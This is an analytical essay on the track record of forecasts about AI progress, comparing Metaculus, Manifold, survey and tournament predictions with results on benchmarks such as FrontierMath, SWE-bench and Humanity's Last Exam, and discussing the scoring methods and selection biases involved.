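FrontierMath is a set of several hundred extremely difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and Epoch AI can check the answer automatically. Most of the problems are private, though OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of them. Within a month of FrontierMath's release, o3 raised the record from 2% to about 25%.

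Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had opened on 4 December, shortly before the jump. By February 2025 its 15 forecasters had a median of 65.7%, with quartiles of 52% and 78.5%. The best score at the end of the year was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI. The median was 25 points too high, and even the lower quartile was 11 points too high. (The 40.7% settled the same question in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Metaculus took its question from that survey, but the value it officially entered is not known.)

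Expectations rose so much after o3 because the record had just gone up more than tenfold and there was still the rest of the year for it to keep rising. Epoch's reviewer wrote in May 2025 that he expected the score to clearly exceed 50%, and he still thinks 75% would have been a reasonable forecast at the time. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a system that could solve most of both would score near 75%. He now thinks he gave too much weight to one big jump. He also thinks the levels don't neatly separate the problems AI systems can solve from those they can't, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

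The starting figure was also high, because it came from OpenAI's own test of o3. Epoch's tests gave o3 at most 18.7%. If OpenAI's setup had kept the same advantage all year, a score of 40.7% in Epoch's tests would have been about 52% in OpenAI's. That would just reach the Metaculus lower quartile, so different test setups could explain perhaps half of the miss.

The median later fell to 42.4%, with 22 forecasters. That is within two points of the result, but the forecast is undated and may have been made near the end of the year. The result was still hard to predict in October 2025, when traders on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* gave a 57% chance to a final score below 35% and only 9% to the range from 40% to 45%. These traders underestimated the result, which forecasters in February had greatly overestimated.

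The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew forecasts from 293 people and resolved no. Their accuracy can't be judged without the probabilities they gave.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium built Humanity's Last Exam because the best models already scored over 90% on tests such as MMLU (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). The exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, and o1 had the highest score at launch, 8.3%. The organizers thought at the time that a score above 50% by the end of 2025 was plausible, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*.

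Metaculus users initially expected more than that. The Metaculus question *What will be the best score by an AI* opened on 18 March 2025, and its first 14 forecasters had a median of 64.6%, with quartiles of 50.6% and 75.1%. With 24 forecasters, the median was 55.4% at one point and 49.3% at another, when the quartiles were 43.5% and 57.4%.

The outcome depends on which source's scores are used. The Center for AI Safety's own dashboard had a top score of 38.3%, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on 2 February 2026, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026). Ten days later, Live Science put the record at 48.4%, for Gemini 3 Deep Think. Since a record can't fall, the score at the end of 2025 was no higher than whichever figure is accepted. The early median was therefore at least 16 points too high, and perhaps 26. The forecast of 49.3% was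 close to Live Science's figure but about 11 points above the dashboard's.

Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* also reports that many leaderboards exclude systems that use tools such as web search, and that people often confuse scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only part. Zoom has a commercial interest in systems with tools, but both distinctions are real, and a forecaster who overlooks them may predict a different score from the one used to resolve the question.

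The exam itself changed in April 2025, after forecasting had begun. The organizers cut it from 2,700 public questions to 2,500, partly by removing those whose answers a web search could find, as Scale AI describes. Suppose a system that scores 48.4% on the final exam would have answered all 200 of the removed questions correctly. On the longer exam it would have scored

$$\frac{0.484 \times 2500 + 200}{2700} \approx 52\%.$$

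So even in this extreme case the change lowered the score by only about 4 points, far less than the early forecast's error.

### The AI 2025 survey

The AI Digest survey gives a much larger sample of forecasts for the same year. It drew 421 people, mostly through posts on X and a newsletter. About half of its questions were about benchmarks related to AI research and development, and the rest covered risks, company revenue and public opinion. Epoch AI reviewed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*.

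This group was unusually likely to expect fast progress, even compared with AI researchers. Nearly three-quarters claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

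| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result at end of 2025 | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8%* |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |

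*Epoch raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after writing its review, so this share may refer to the older figure.

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right because it pooled two groups that erred in opposite directions. The median among people who answered before o3's release was about 30% below the result, and the median among those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it. Still, the later respondents overreacted to o3 much less than the 15 people on Metaculus did, though both groups had the same news and answered the same question.

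RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making code for a graphics chip run faster. A score of 0 is the performance of the starting code, and 1 is that of human experts. The result of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems. Epoch notes that two other strong models of late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, might have scored higher if anyone had tested them, in which case the forecast was too low.

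The clearest underestimate was on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. Respondents expected the top score to rise by 27 points, but it rose by 47. Epoch's reviewer concluded from the few dozen written explanations that many respondents had judged the tasks to be hard without extending the existing trend. Others expected laboratories to keep high scores quiet, because skill at hacking would invite scrutiny. These respondents may have judged the models' abilities correctly and misjudged only what developers would publish.

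Epoch called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result stood at 66.3%. With the result at 72.6%, the forecast is off by almost 13 points, which is harder to call close. OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, and its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025. Part of the error may therefore come from scoring the forecast on a different version of the test than the one it was made for.

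Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. Those with later dates were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Two people can expect the same scores next year and still give AGI dates decades apart, because they disagree about whether benchmarks measure most of what matters.

### Three forecasts for SWE-bench

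SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A system has to change the code so that it passes a set of automatic tests. Three groups forecast the best score at the end of 2025, and their medians were 14 points apart:

| Group | Forecasters | Median | Error against 80.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, by December 2024 | 5 | 79.8% | 1 point too low |
| AI 2025 survey | 378 | 88% | 7 points too high |
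| Metaculus, February 2025 | 10 | 94.2% | 13 points too high |

The smallest group of forecasters came closest, probably by luck. The least accurate forecast was for Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025), a version of the question that Harvard's AI Safety Student Team set up and closed after eight days. Even the forecast's lower quartile, 90.5%, was well above the result.

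Forecasters also overestimated progress on a related date question. The median of 13 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) was September 2025, but at the end of that month the record was still more than nine points short. Counting only date questions that have resolved leaves out misses like this one.

Epoch's reviewer found the slow finish slightly puzzling, because he thought only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty and at least one model had been able to solve 87% of them all. OpenAI later examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (82 problems, or about 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*. A system that solved everything correctly might therefore score only about 84%, unless its solutions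 happened to match what the faulty tests require. If so, forecasts of 88% and 94% were wrong mostly because of flaws in the test. Scores also depend on the test setup. They rose significantly in February 2026, when Epoch gave models better software and longer limits, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

The year before, the crowd had come closer on an earlier version. Metaculus' *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024) resolved at 29.4%, against a last median of 30.9%. But forecasting stayed open until the final day, so the last median is weak evidence of foresight.

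Sometimes a forecast misses because people stop running the test. In *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset*, elifland (2022) asked about QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts. The community prediction for January 2025 was 80.6%, and the result was 69.7%. Developers had probably lost interest in reporting the score, since it is hard to believe that the best models of 2024 read that much worse than forecasters had expected. They may be losing interest in RE-Bench too. The median for Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025) moved from March 2027, with 13 forecasters, to November 2027, with 64.

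### Revenue, risk levels and public concern

The survey's largest error was in forecasting revenue. Respondents expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the result.

The median forecast was too low partly because the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, when the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point, still more than a quarter too low. Revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8. Respondents might also have confused annualized revenue with the total for the year, but few of their written explanations show signs of this.

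By contrast, respondents overestimated how much public concern would grow. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%, but roughly 0.6% did. Epoch's reviewer suspects that many respondents picked a small round number.

The survey also covered the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for autonomous behaviour, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, about what a constant 50% would earn, and most of the error comes from the weapons question. Many respondents had argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats. They overlooked the other way to reach the higher level, which was to give meaningful help to people with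 only basic training. (A fourth question, on persuasion, became void when OpenAI dropped the category.)

Even people who expected very fast progress underestimated how quickly AI companies would grow and overestimated how much the public would worry. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the group's benchmark forecasts as about right. That is fair for the median forecasts on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, but somewhat generous for Cybench.

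### The jumps of 2026

The errors in benchmark forecasts for 2025 were no longer mostly in one direction, at least in forecasts made by people who had followed o3 closely. In early 2026, several forecasts began to look too low again.

The best evidence concerns time horizons. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a software task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time. In December 2025, traders on Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* centered their forecast on 8 to 12 hours and gave only a 15% chance to 16 hours or more. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

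Ajeya Cotra, who had placed third in the AI 2025 survey, made a bolder forecast. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was just under five hours, she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March, she had called her software forecasts much too conservative in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). A researcher wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that models released in late 2025 had also beaten his expectations, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had then beaten them again.

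People are more likely to write such posts when they have been surprised, so the posts overstate how often forecasts fell short. Cotra's own list of misses isn't clear-cut either. She had predicted that AI wouldn't be able to produce a paper for a top mathematics journal. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she set out to concede that it now could, but found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed. METR's numbers are also becoming harder to interpret because it has too few very long tasks to measure the latest models well. It considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

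A Metaculus time-horizon question for 2026 avoids some of this uncertainty because it requires 80% reliability on tasks that take experts three hours. Traders on a market tied to it, Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon*, put the chance at 79% in March. Experts surveyed in the spring by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of the year, and Mythos Preview nearly reached that on 8 May, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Another Metaculus question, about an eight-hour horizon at 80% reliability for a model of a particular size, has only two forecasters.

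Mathematics produced the largest apparent miss. In February 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* expected a best score of around 64% for the year on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, and gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch had revised FrontierMath in June, after finding errors in 42% of all its problems. The traders made their forecasts before that revision, when the errors may have been lowering every model's score, although the market's rules allow for an updated version of similar difficulty. The same errors may also have lowered the 2025 result of 40.7% and made the Metaculus forecast of 65.7% look worse than it was.

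Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* had 143 forecasters and covered four tests up to September 2026. The site annulled the Tier 4 part, probably because the test had changed, so that part won't count in the Metaculus record. In August, the forecasts for two of the other tests were 91% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC, and 87.4% on a revised version of OSWorld. These forecasts were made too close to the deadline to be much of a test of foresight.

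ARC-AGI-2 has drawn a large crowd of forecasters, unlike the other hard tests. According to ARC Prize, the winner of a 2025 contest on it scored only 24%, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. That summer, 124 people forecast the contest's leading score on 31 August in Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025), and their median was also 24%. The two figures come from different sets of puzzles, so the match doesn't prove the forecast was accurate. For the highest score by any system before 2027, the median forecast rose from 92.7% with 739 forecasters to 96.5% with 755, and the later forecast had quartiles of 94.4% and 98.3%. Sixteen newcomers could hardly have moved the median that far by themselves, so most of the rise probably came from earlier forecasters reacting to new scores. When the question resolves, the forecasts worth checking will be those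 from the start of 2026, before the new scores.

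## Studies that score all of Metaculus's AI questions

The milestones discussed so far were hand-picked, often because the result was surprising. The full set of AI questions that Metaculus has resolved is a fairer sample. Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organization Rethink Priorities, scored such a set in July 2021. Vasco Grilo did so in March 2023, in *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, and Metaculus did so in May 2023. Dillon checked the direction of the errors, while Grilo and Metaculus mostly disagreed about whether the forecasts were much better than chance.

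### Expected and actual developments

Dillon started with 259 questions, 169 from the site's category for AI and machine learning and 90 from a separate AI section. Only 64 had resolved and were informative about the pace of progress: 41 binary questions, 16 numeric and 7 date. For each one, he used the community prediction a quarter of the way through the time it was open. This excluded the forecasts of 1% or 99% that people make once the answer is obvious, but it also meant that some questions had few predictions. The median question in the AI section had only 12 by that point, compared with 39 for the others.

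The 41 binary questions asked whether some development would happen by a given date. Adding up the forecast probabilities gives an expected total of about 17.5 developments, and 11 happened. If the forecasts had been right and the questions independent, there would have been a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer. The lower quartile of the forecasts on each question came closer, with an expected total of 13.7 and a 25% chance of 11 or fewer.

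Dillon called this weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress, partly because the outcomes of AI questions tend to be correlated. The 41 questions also had very short horizons, with a median of 77 days and none longer than a year. Over a few weeks, the outcome may depend on whether anyone tries. Dillon found that some results had not improved, apparently because nobody had tried to improve them, and one question required a journal submission that the developers hadn't made.

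Forecasters may also overestimate how often events happen on any subject, not just AI. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* (Dillon 2021) covers 798 resolved binary Metaculus questions on all subjects. Events happened less often than forecasters expected, and the gap was larger for forecasts made further ahead. Dillon suggested that people are reluctant to give a very low probability to something that sounds plausible. But this can't fully explain the AI result, because forecasts in this larger sample were well calibrated when made less than a year ahead.

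### Bias and overconfidence

Of the 16 numeric questions, eight resolved in the direction of faster progress than forecast and eight in the direction of slower progress. For questions about safety, Dillon counted less safe outcomes as "faster". Only two results fell between the forecast's lower and upper quartiles, where half of them should have been. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated crowd would get two or fewer results in that range about once in 480 tries.

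The forecasters were therefore overconfident but not biased. Correcting for this means widening the range around the median without moving the median. The two results that fell in the middle half were both counts of research papers, which Dillon thought were easier to extrapolate than most of the other quantities. One of the biggest misses was the price of graphics cards during the shortage.

On the binary questions the two problems came apart the other way. The community's Brier score was 0.2027, and Dillon calculated that perfectly calibrated forecasts of the same boldness would average 0.2032. A score that good seems hard to square with expecting 17.5 developments and getting 11. A made-up example shows how both can be true:

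| Forecast | Questions | Expected to happen | Happened | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 70% | 10 | 7 | 5 | 2.9 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4.2 |

The average Brier score is 4.2/20 = 0.21, exactly what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect from these probabilities. But the 30% and 70% forecasts were both too high. This made the score lower than expected on the 30% forecasts and higher than expected on the 70% forecasts, and the two differences cancel. A Brier score can therefore match its expected value even when every group of forecasts errs in the same direction.

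The crowd in Dillon's larger sample was both biased and underconfident. He found that its Brier score would have been best if every forecast had been moved about 30% further from 50%, turning a 30% forecast into roughly 24%. Forecasters gave too many middling probabilities to things that mostly didn't happen.

Metaculus found a similar split between question types in 2023. Its second aggregate, which makes forecasts more extreme, beat the community prediction on binary AI questions but did slightly worse on numeric and date questions. Mühlbacher explained in the comments that the community was already overconfident on the worst-scoring of these, so making the forecasts more extreme made them worse. Together with Dillon's data, this suggests that forecasters were overconfident about quantities. The evidence that they were biased in one direction is weaker, and in Dillon's data it suggests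 they expected too much progress.

### The selection effect in date questions

The results on Dillon's date questions seem to show the opposite. Seven of the 41 had resolved. Six of those resolved earlier than the median forecast, and five of the six resolved before the lower quartile. Anyone who looked only at the resolved questions would conclude that forecasters had badly underestimated progress.

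But a set of perfectly calibrated forecasts would look much the same. Take 40 questions that open on the same day, each with a median of ten years, and suppose the waiting times are exponential, so that an event which hasn't happened yet is always equally likely to happen in the next month. The chance that it happens within $t$ years is

$$P(T \le t) = 1 - 2^{-t/10}.$$

After three years this is 18.8%, so about 7.5 of the 40 questions will have resolved. All of them are early, since the lower quartile is at about 4.2 years and the median is still seven years away. Their outcome percentiles average about 0.09, while unbiased forecasts should average 0.5. This happens even though nothing is wrong with the forecasts, because the average leaves out the 32 or 33 events that haven't happened yet, including all the late ones.

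The number of resolved questions does show whether the forecasts were too slow. The table keeps the forecast median at ten years and changes the true one:

| True median wait | Resolved within three years, out of 40 | Earlier than the forecast median |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 13.6 | all |
| 10 years | 7.5 | all |
| 20 years | 4.0 | all |

Even if progress is half as fast as forecast, every question that has resolved so far will have resolved early. Telling the three cases apart requires counting the open questions too, and comparing how many of the whole set have resolved with how many should have by now. With 40 questions, chance alone would usually put the number resolved between about 5 and 10, so a moderate bias could still go unnoticed.

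Dillon made this correction. He could read only quartiles from the data, which gave him four groups of questions:

| Probability of happening by mid-2021 | Questions | Expected to resolve | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 2 |
| Total | 41 | 5.75 to 16 | 7 |

The expected numbers are calculated from the upper and lower limits of each group. Seven is near the bottom of the expected range, so forecasters no longer appear to have underestimated progress. The results instead hint that they expected events too soon. Among the 11 questions with at least a 25% chance, four had resolved, while the forecasts implied at least 5.75, but chance could easily explain the difference.

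The correction also relies on people resolving questions on time. Comments on one of the open questions in the bottom group of the table suggest that it may be overdue for resolution. Someone who had written many unresolved AI questions told Dillon that he planned to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but he hadn't done so eighteen months later. If some of the events in those questions had already happened, Dillon's count and his estimate of the pace were both too low.

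### The same effect in yes-or-no questions

A binary question with a distant deadline has the same problem, because it can resolve yes at any time but usually can't resolve no until the deadline. The question about a model with 100 trillion parameters resolved yes in 2022, nearly four years before its deadline. If nobody had trained such a model, the question would still have been open when Grilo and Metaculus collected their data, and neither could have scored it.

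In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. Scoring only the events whose outcomes were already known made the forecaster's probabilities look too low. This apparent bias disappeared once all the deadlines had passed.

He then looked at 2,018 binary Metaculus questions that had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 of them had a scheduled resolution date still in the future, but including them raised how often events happened, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. That distortion is small for the site as a whole but probably larger for AI questions, which stay open longer. In Grilo's data from March 2023, the average AI question was due to be open for 23 years, compared with 15 years for questions on all subjects, and a quarter of the AI questions had resolved, compared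 with 44% overall.

Lehmann's remedy is to leave out every question whose scheduled date hasn't arrived, even if the answer is known. He reports that Metaculus does this on its public track-record page. This discards some data. He prefers forecasts that spread the probability over time, since they show how much of it lay before today. Metaculus date questions already have this form, so Dillon could use the open ones.

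### What "near chance" meant

In March 2023 Grilo looked up the community's Brier scores on Metaculus's track-record page. Averaged over the whole time that questions were open, the score was 0.237 for the "artificial intelligence" category and 0.126 for all subjects together. He wrote that the AI forecasts performed close to randomly because 0.237 is so close to 0.25.

"Chance" here means forecasting 50% on every question. By Grilo's figures, about 36.5% of the category's binary questions had resolved yes, and forecasting 36.5% on every one would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the community. But nobody could have known that percentage in advance.

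In its reply, Metaculus widened the sample to all the categories about AI. This gave 64 resolved binary questions with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people, and 88 numeric and date questions with 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 people. (Dillon's 64 questions were a different set, of all three types.) The scores are averages over time:

| | Brier score, binary | CRPS, numeric and date |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
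| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The 0.237 came from a category that held 46 of the 64 questions, so Metaculus's description of it as "only a small subset" of its AI questions is hard to accept. The other 18 must have scored much better, averaging around 0.15, to lower the overall score that much. Both scores are correct for the questions they cover, but the result depends heavily on which questions one counts as being about AI.

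The second part of Metaculus's reply was about how hard the questions were to predict. For an event with probability $p$, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an expected Brier score of $p(1-p)$, which is above 0.207 when $p$ is between about 29% and 71%. Metaculus also simulated the 64 questions on the assumption that its average forecasts were perfectly calibrated, and nearly a quarter of the simulated scores were worse than 0.207. It concluded that the forecasts can't be called near chance if perfect calibration can't be ruled out.

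That last step doesn't work. Someone who forecasts 36.5% on every question is perfectly calibrated if 36.5% of the events happen, even though they know nothing about which ones will. To be useful, forecasts also have to be higher for the events that happen than for those that don't, and a calibration test can't establish that.

Grilo's own follow-up does more to answer his criticism. Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information*, built a simple rival that used only what was known when each question opened. For a question in a category where $s$ of $n$ earlier questions had resolved yes, it forecast

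$$p = \frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession. After 4 yeses in 10 questions, for example, it gives 5/12, or about 42%. On 56 AI questions, the rule scored 0.248, hardly better than always forecasting 50%. The community scored 0.210 on the 64 questions that Metaculus later used, so its forecasts contained information beyond the past frequency of yes answers. But the rule beat the community in two categories with seven questions each.

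Grilo pointed out that a forecaster would score 0.21 by always giving 54% to the right answer, and thought a change from 50% to 54% would rarely alter a decision. But a forecaster who gave 70% each time and was right seven times in ten would also score 0.21, and those forecasts could alter many decisions. Grilo acknowledged that the benefit on individual questions would be greater than his average suggests.

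It is unclear how much luck contributed to the community's lead of 0.043 over a constant 50% forecast. If the scores of individual questions have a standard deviation of about 0.2, which is plausible for forecasts like these, an average over 64 independent questions has a standard error of 0.025. The lead is less than twice that. Metaculus called the lead significant but gave no probability for it.

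It did give one for the numeric and date questions, where the chance of luck producing the whole lead was below 0.1%. The CRPS of 0.096 equals the score of a forecast that names a single value with certainty and misses by 9.6% of the question's range. It is 44% below the score of a flat forecast, while the binary score is only 17% below its baseline. However, a flat forecast is easy to beat, especially on date questions whose ranges run for decades, because it gives the 2070s the same probability as the 2020s, even though the questions that had resolved by 2023 could not have resolved in the 2070s.

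"Near chance" was too harsh a description of the average forecast's accuracy. The community forecast beat both a constant 50% forecast and one based on past frequencies, clearly on numeric and date questions and less clearly on binary ones. A reader noted that Metaculus has an obvious interest in this result and asked for the data and code. Mühlbacher pointed to the site's public data service and offered to send the code, which was part of a larger project and not yet tidy. The reply did not include accuracy at different lead times, where Grilo's case is stronger.

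### Accuracy by lead time

When a reader asked Grilo about forecasts made well before the outcome, he posted these average Brier scores for the community prediction:

| Time before resolution | All subjects | Questions | AI | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.092 | 1,710 | 0.198 | 46 |
| 1 month | 0.112 | 1,463 | 0.205 | 40 |
| 6 months | 0.127 | 777 | 0.240 | 21 |
| 1 year | 0.145 | 334 | 0.254 | 13 |
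| 3 years | 0.133 | 57 | 0.292 | 1 |
| 5 years | 0.278 | 8 | – | 0 |

Six months ahead, the AI forecasts were barely better than a constant 50%, and a year ahead they were slightly worse. Taken literally, this means the crowd's year-ahead forecasts about AI were not useful.

The samples are too small to take it literally. A question that stood at 10% a year before resolving yes would score 0.81, and removing one such question from the 13 would lower the average from 0.254 to 0.208. Each row also covers a different set of questions, since only those that had been open for a year can have a one-year score. Grilo noted that questions that stay open longer resolve yes less often, which makes a low score easier to get. This may be why the all-subjects score is better at three years than at one.

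The Metaculus prediction is another reason for doubt. On the same AI questions it scored 0.128 at resolution and 0.107 a year before, so it was apparently more accurate a year out. On the single question with a three-year forecast, the community was 54 percentage points from the truth and the Metaculus prediction was 8. Two aggregates of the same people's forecasts shouldn't show opposite trends if lead time drives them. With only 13 questions, a few cases in which the better forecasters disagreed with the rest could produce the difference. Today's AGI dates are community predictions, so the Metaculus prediction's better scores are little help in judging them.

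Comparing early and average scores for the same questions is safer. In Grilo's follow-up, the community scored 0.226 on the 64 AI questions a tenth of the way through their open period and averaged 0.210 over the whole period. For all subjects, the early score was 0.160 and the average was 0.127. Early AI forecasts were therefore a little better than a constant 50%, and they improved less over time than forecasts across all subjects.

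The score for AI questions was poor even at resolution, more than twice the score for all subjects, so the difficulty of forecasting far ahead can't fully explain it. Some questions stop taking forecasts long before they resolve, and forecasters may also have been unsure how an administrator would read the rules. Among 33 AI questions, Grilo found almost no correlation (0.03) between the time from publication to resolution and the Brier score, although with so few questions the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4.

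Grilo's table is evidence that AI forecasts made a year ahead were unreliable. Since Brier scores don't show the direction of an error, the table gives no reason to move a median date earlier or later.

### Scores published since 2023

No study since Metaculus's reply seems to have scored the community's forecasts on AI questions separately. The newer figures cover all subjects and look much better. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) reports a community Brier score of 0.084 on 568 binary questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025 and had at least 20 forecasters. He sorted the questions into topics such as technology and health, but had no separate topic for AI.

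Spiro's 0.084 probably isn't comparable with Grilo's 0.126 for all subjects. It is closer to the 0.092 that Grilo found at resolution, which suggests that Spiro used late forecasts. The same confusion arose on the track-record page in 2023, when a reader couldn't reproduce Grilo's figure. By default, the page scored forecasts at resolution rather than at all times, which made the crowd look about a quarter more accurate.

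*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) says that Metaculus community predictions over the previous five years matched outcomes closely, but the figure it gives seems inconsistent with that. It reports that about half of the observed frequencies fell inside a 90% interval around perfect calibration, when about 90% should have if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. The paper may have mislabeled a 50% interval, which Metaculus used in its 2023 study and which should contain about half of the frequencies. If the interval really was 90%, the figure is evidence against good calibration.

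Metaculus has since turned to studying how well AI systems forecast compared with human forecasters, and *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) collects 11 of its analyses from October 2024 to May 2026. The main scores for human forecasts *about* AI therefore still date from the spring of 2023, within about two months of GPT-4's release. They don't cover the olympiad gold medals, o3 or the benchmark forecasts for 2025.

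## How superforecasters and experts did on the same milestones

In a separate 2022 tournament, superforecasters and subject experts forecast some of the same milestones. Enough of the tournament's questions have resolved to compare these groups with Metaculus, whose record alone can't show whether its errors about AI come from its users or from the difficulty of the subject.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

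The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats to humanity. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-stage process in which participants refined their forecasts by discussing them in teams. The organizers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good written arguments. No one can check forecasts about the distant future for decades, so for those questions the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

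Nobody could update a forecast after 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. All the forecasts are therefore early, unlike many Metaculus medians.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

### Four AI milestones

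For each AI milestone, the institute reports the probability each group gave to the actual outcome. For the three test scores, this is presumably the probability of a score at least as high as the real one.

| Milestone | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
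| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four milestones, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The size of the experts' error varied a lot. On QuALITY, a reading test, they gave a 43.5% chance to a score at least as high as the actual one, so the result was only slightly above the middle of their forecast.

The institute calculated the olympiad figures of 2.3% and 8.6% from people's forecasts of the year in which an AI would win gold. On the tournament's question about the date of advanced AI, people gave the years by which they considered it 5%, 50% and 95% likely. If the olympiad question had the same format, the 2.3% comes from extending a curve below 5%, the lowest probability anyone stated. It's safer to read it as "under 5%".

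The olympiad question also has the selection problem that affects all date questions, so including it makes the forecasts look worse. Without that question, the average probability rises to 12% for superforecasters and 30% for experts.

A rough test shows how unusual those three results would be for an unbiased, well-calibrated group. Multiply the three probabilities together and call the product $p$. If the questions were independent, the chance of getting a product that small or smaller would be

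$$P = p\left(1 - \ln p + \frac{(\ln p)^2}{2}\right).$$

This gives about 4% for superforecasters and 28% for experts. Chance could easily explain the experts' errors but is less likely to explain the superforecasters'. The same improvements in language models raised all three scores, though, so the evidence is weaker than the 4% suggests.

The expert sample may also have been very small. Hadshar reports that only nine AI experts forecast the date of advanced AI and five answered another question about AGI, compared with about 30 superforecasters on each. If as few experts forecast the benchmarks, one or two people could have changed the expert figures considerably.

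### What superforecasters knew about MATH

Some of the gap between the groups may come from who had heard about Minerva's record MATH score of 30 June 2022. Forecasters submitted their first-stage forecasts around July. Steinhardt writes in *AI forecasting two years in* that superforecasters were then 95% sure the 2024 record would be no higher than 55%. He thinks they had missed Minerva, perhaps because they ran out of time, whereas the experts may have heard about it.

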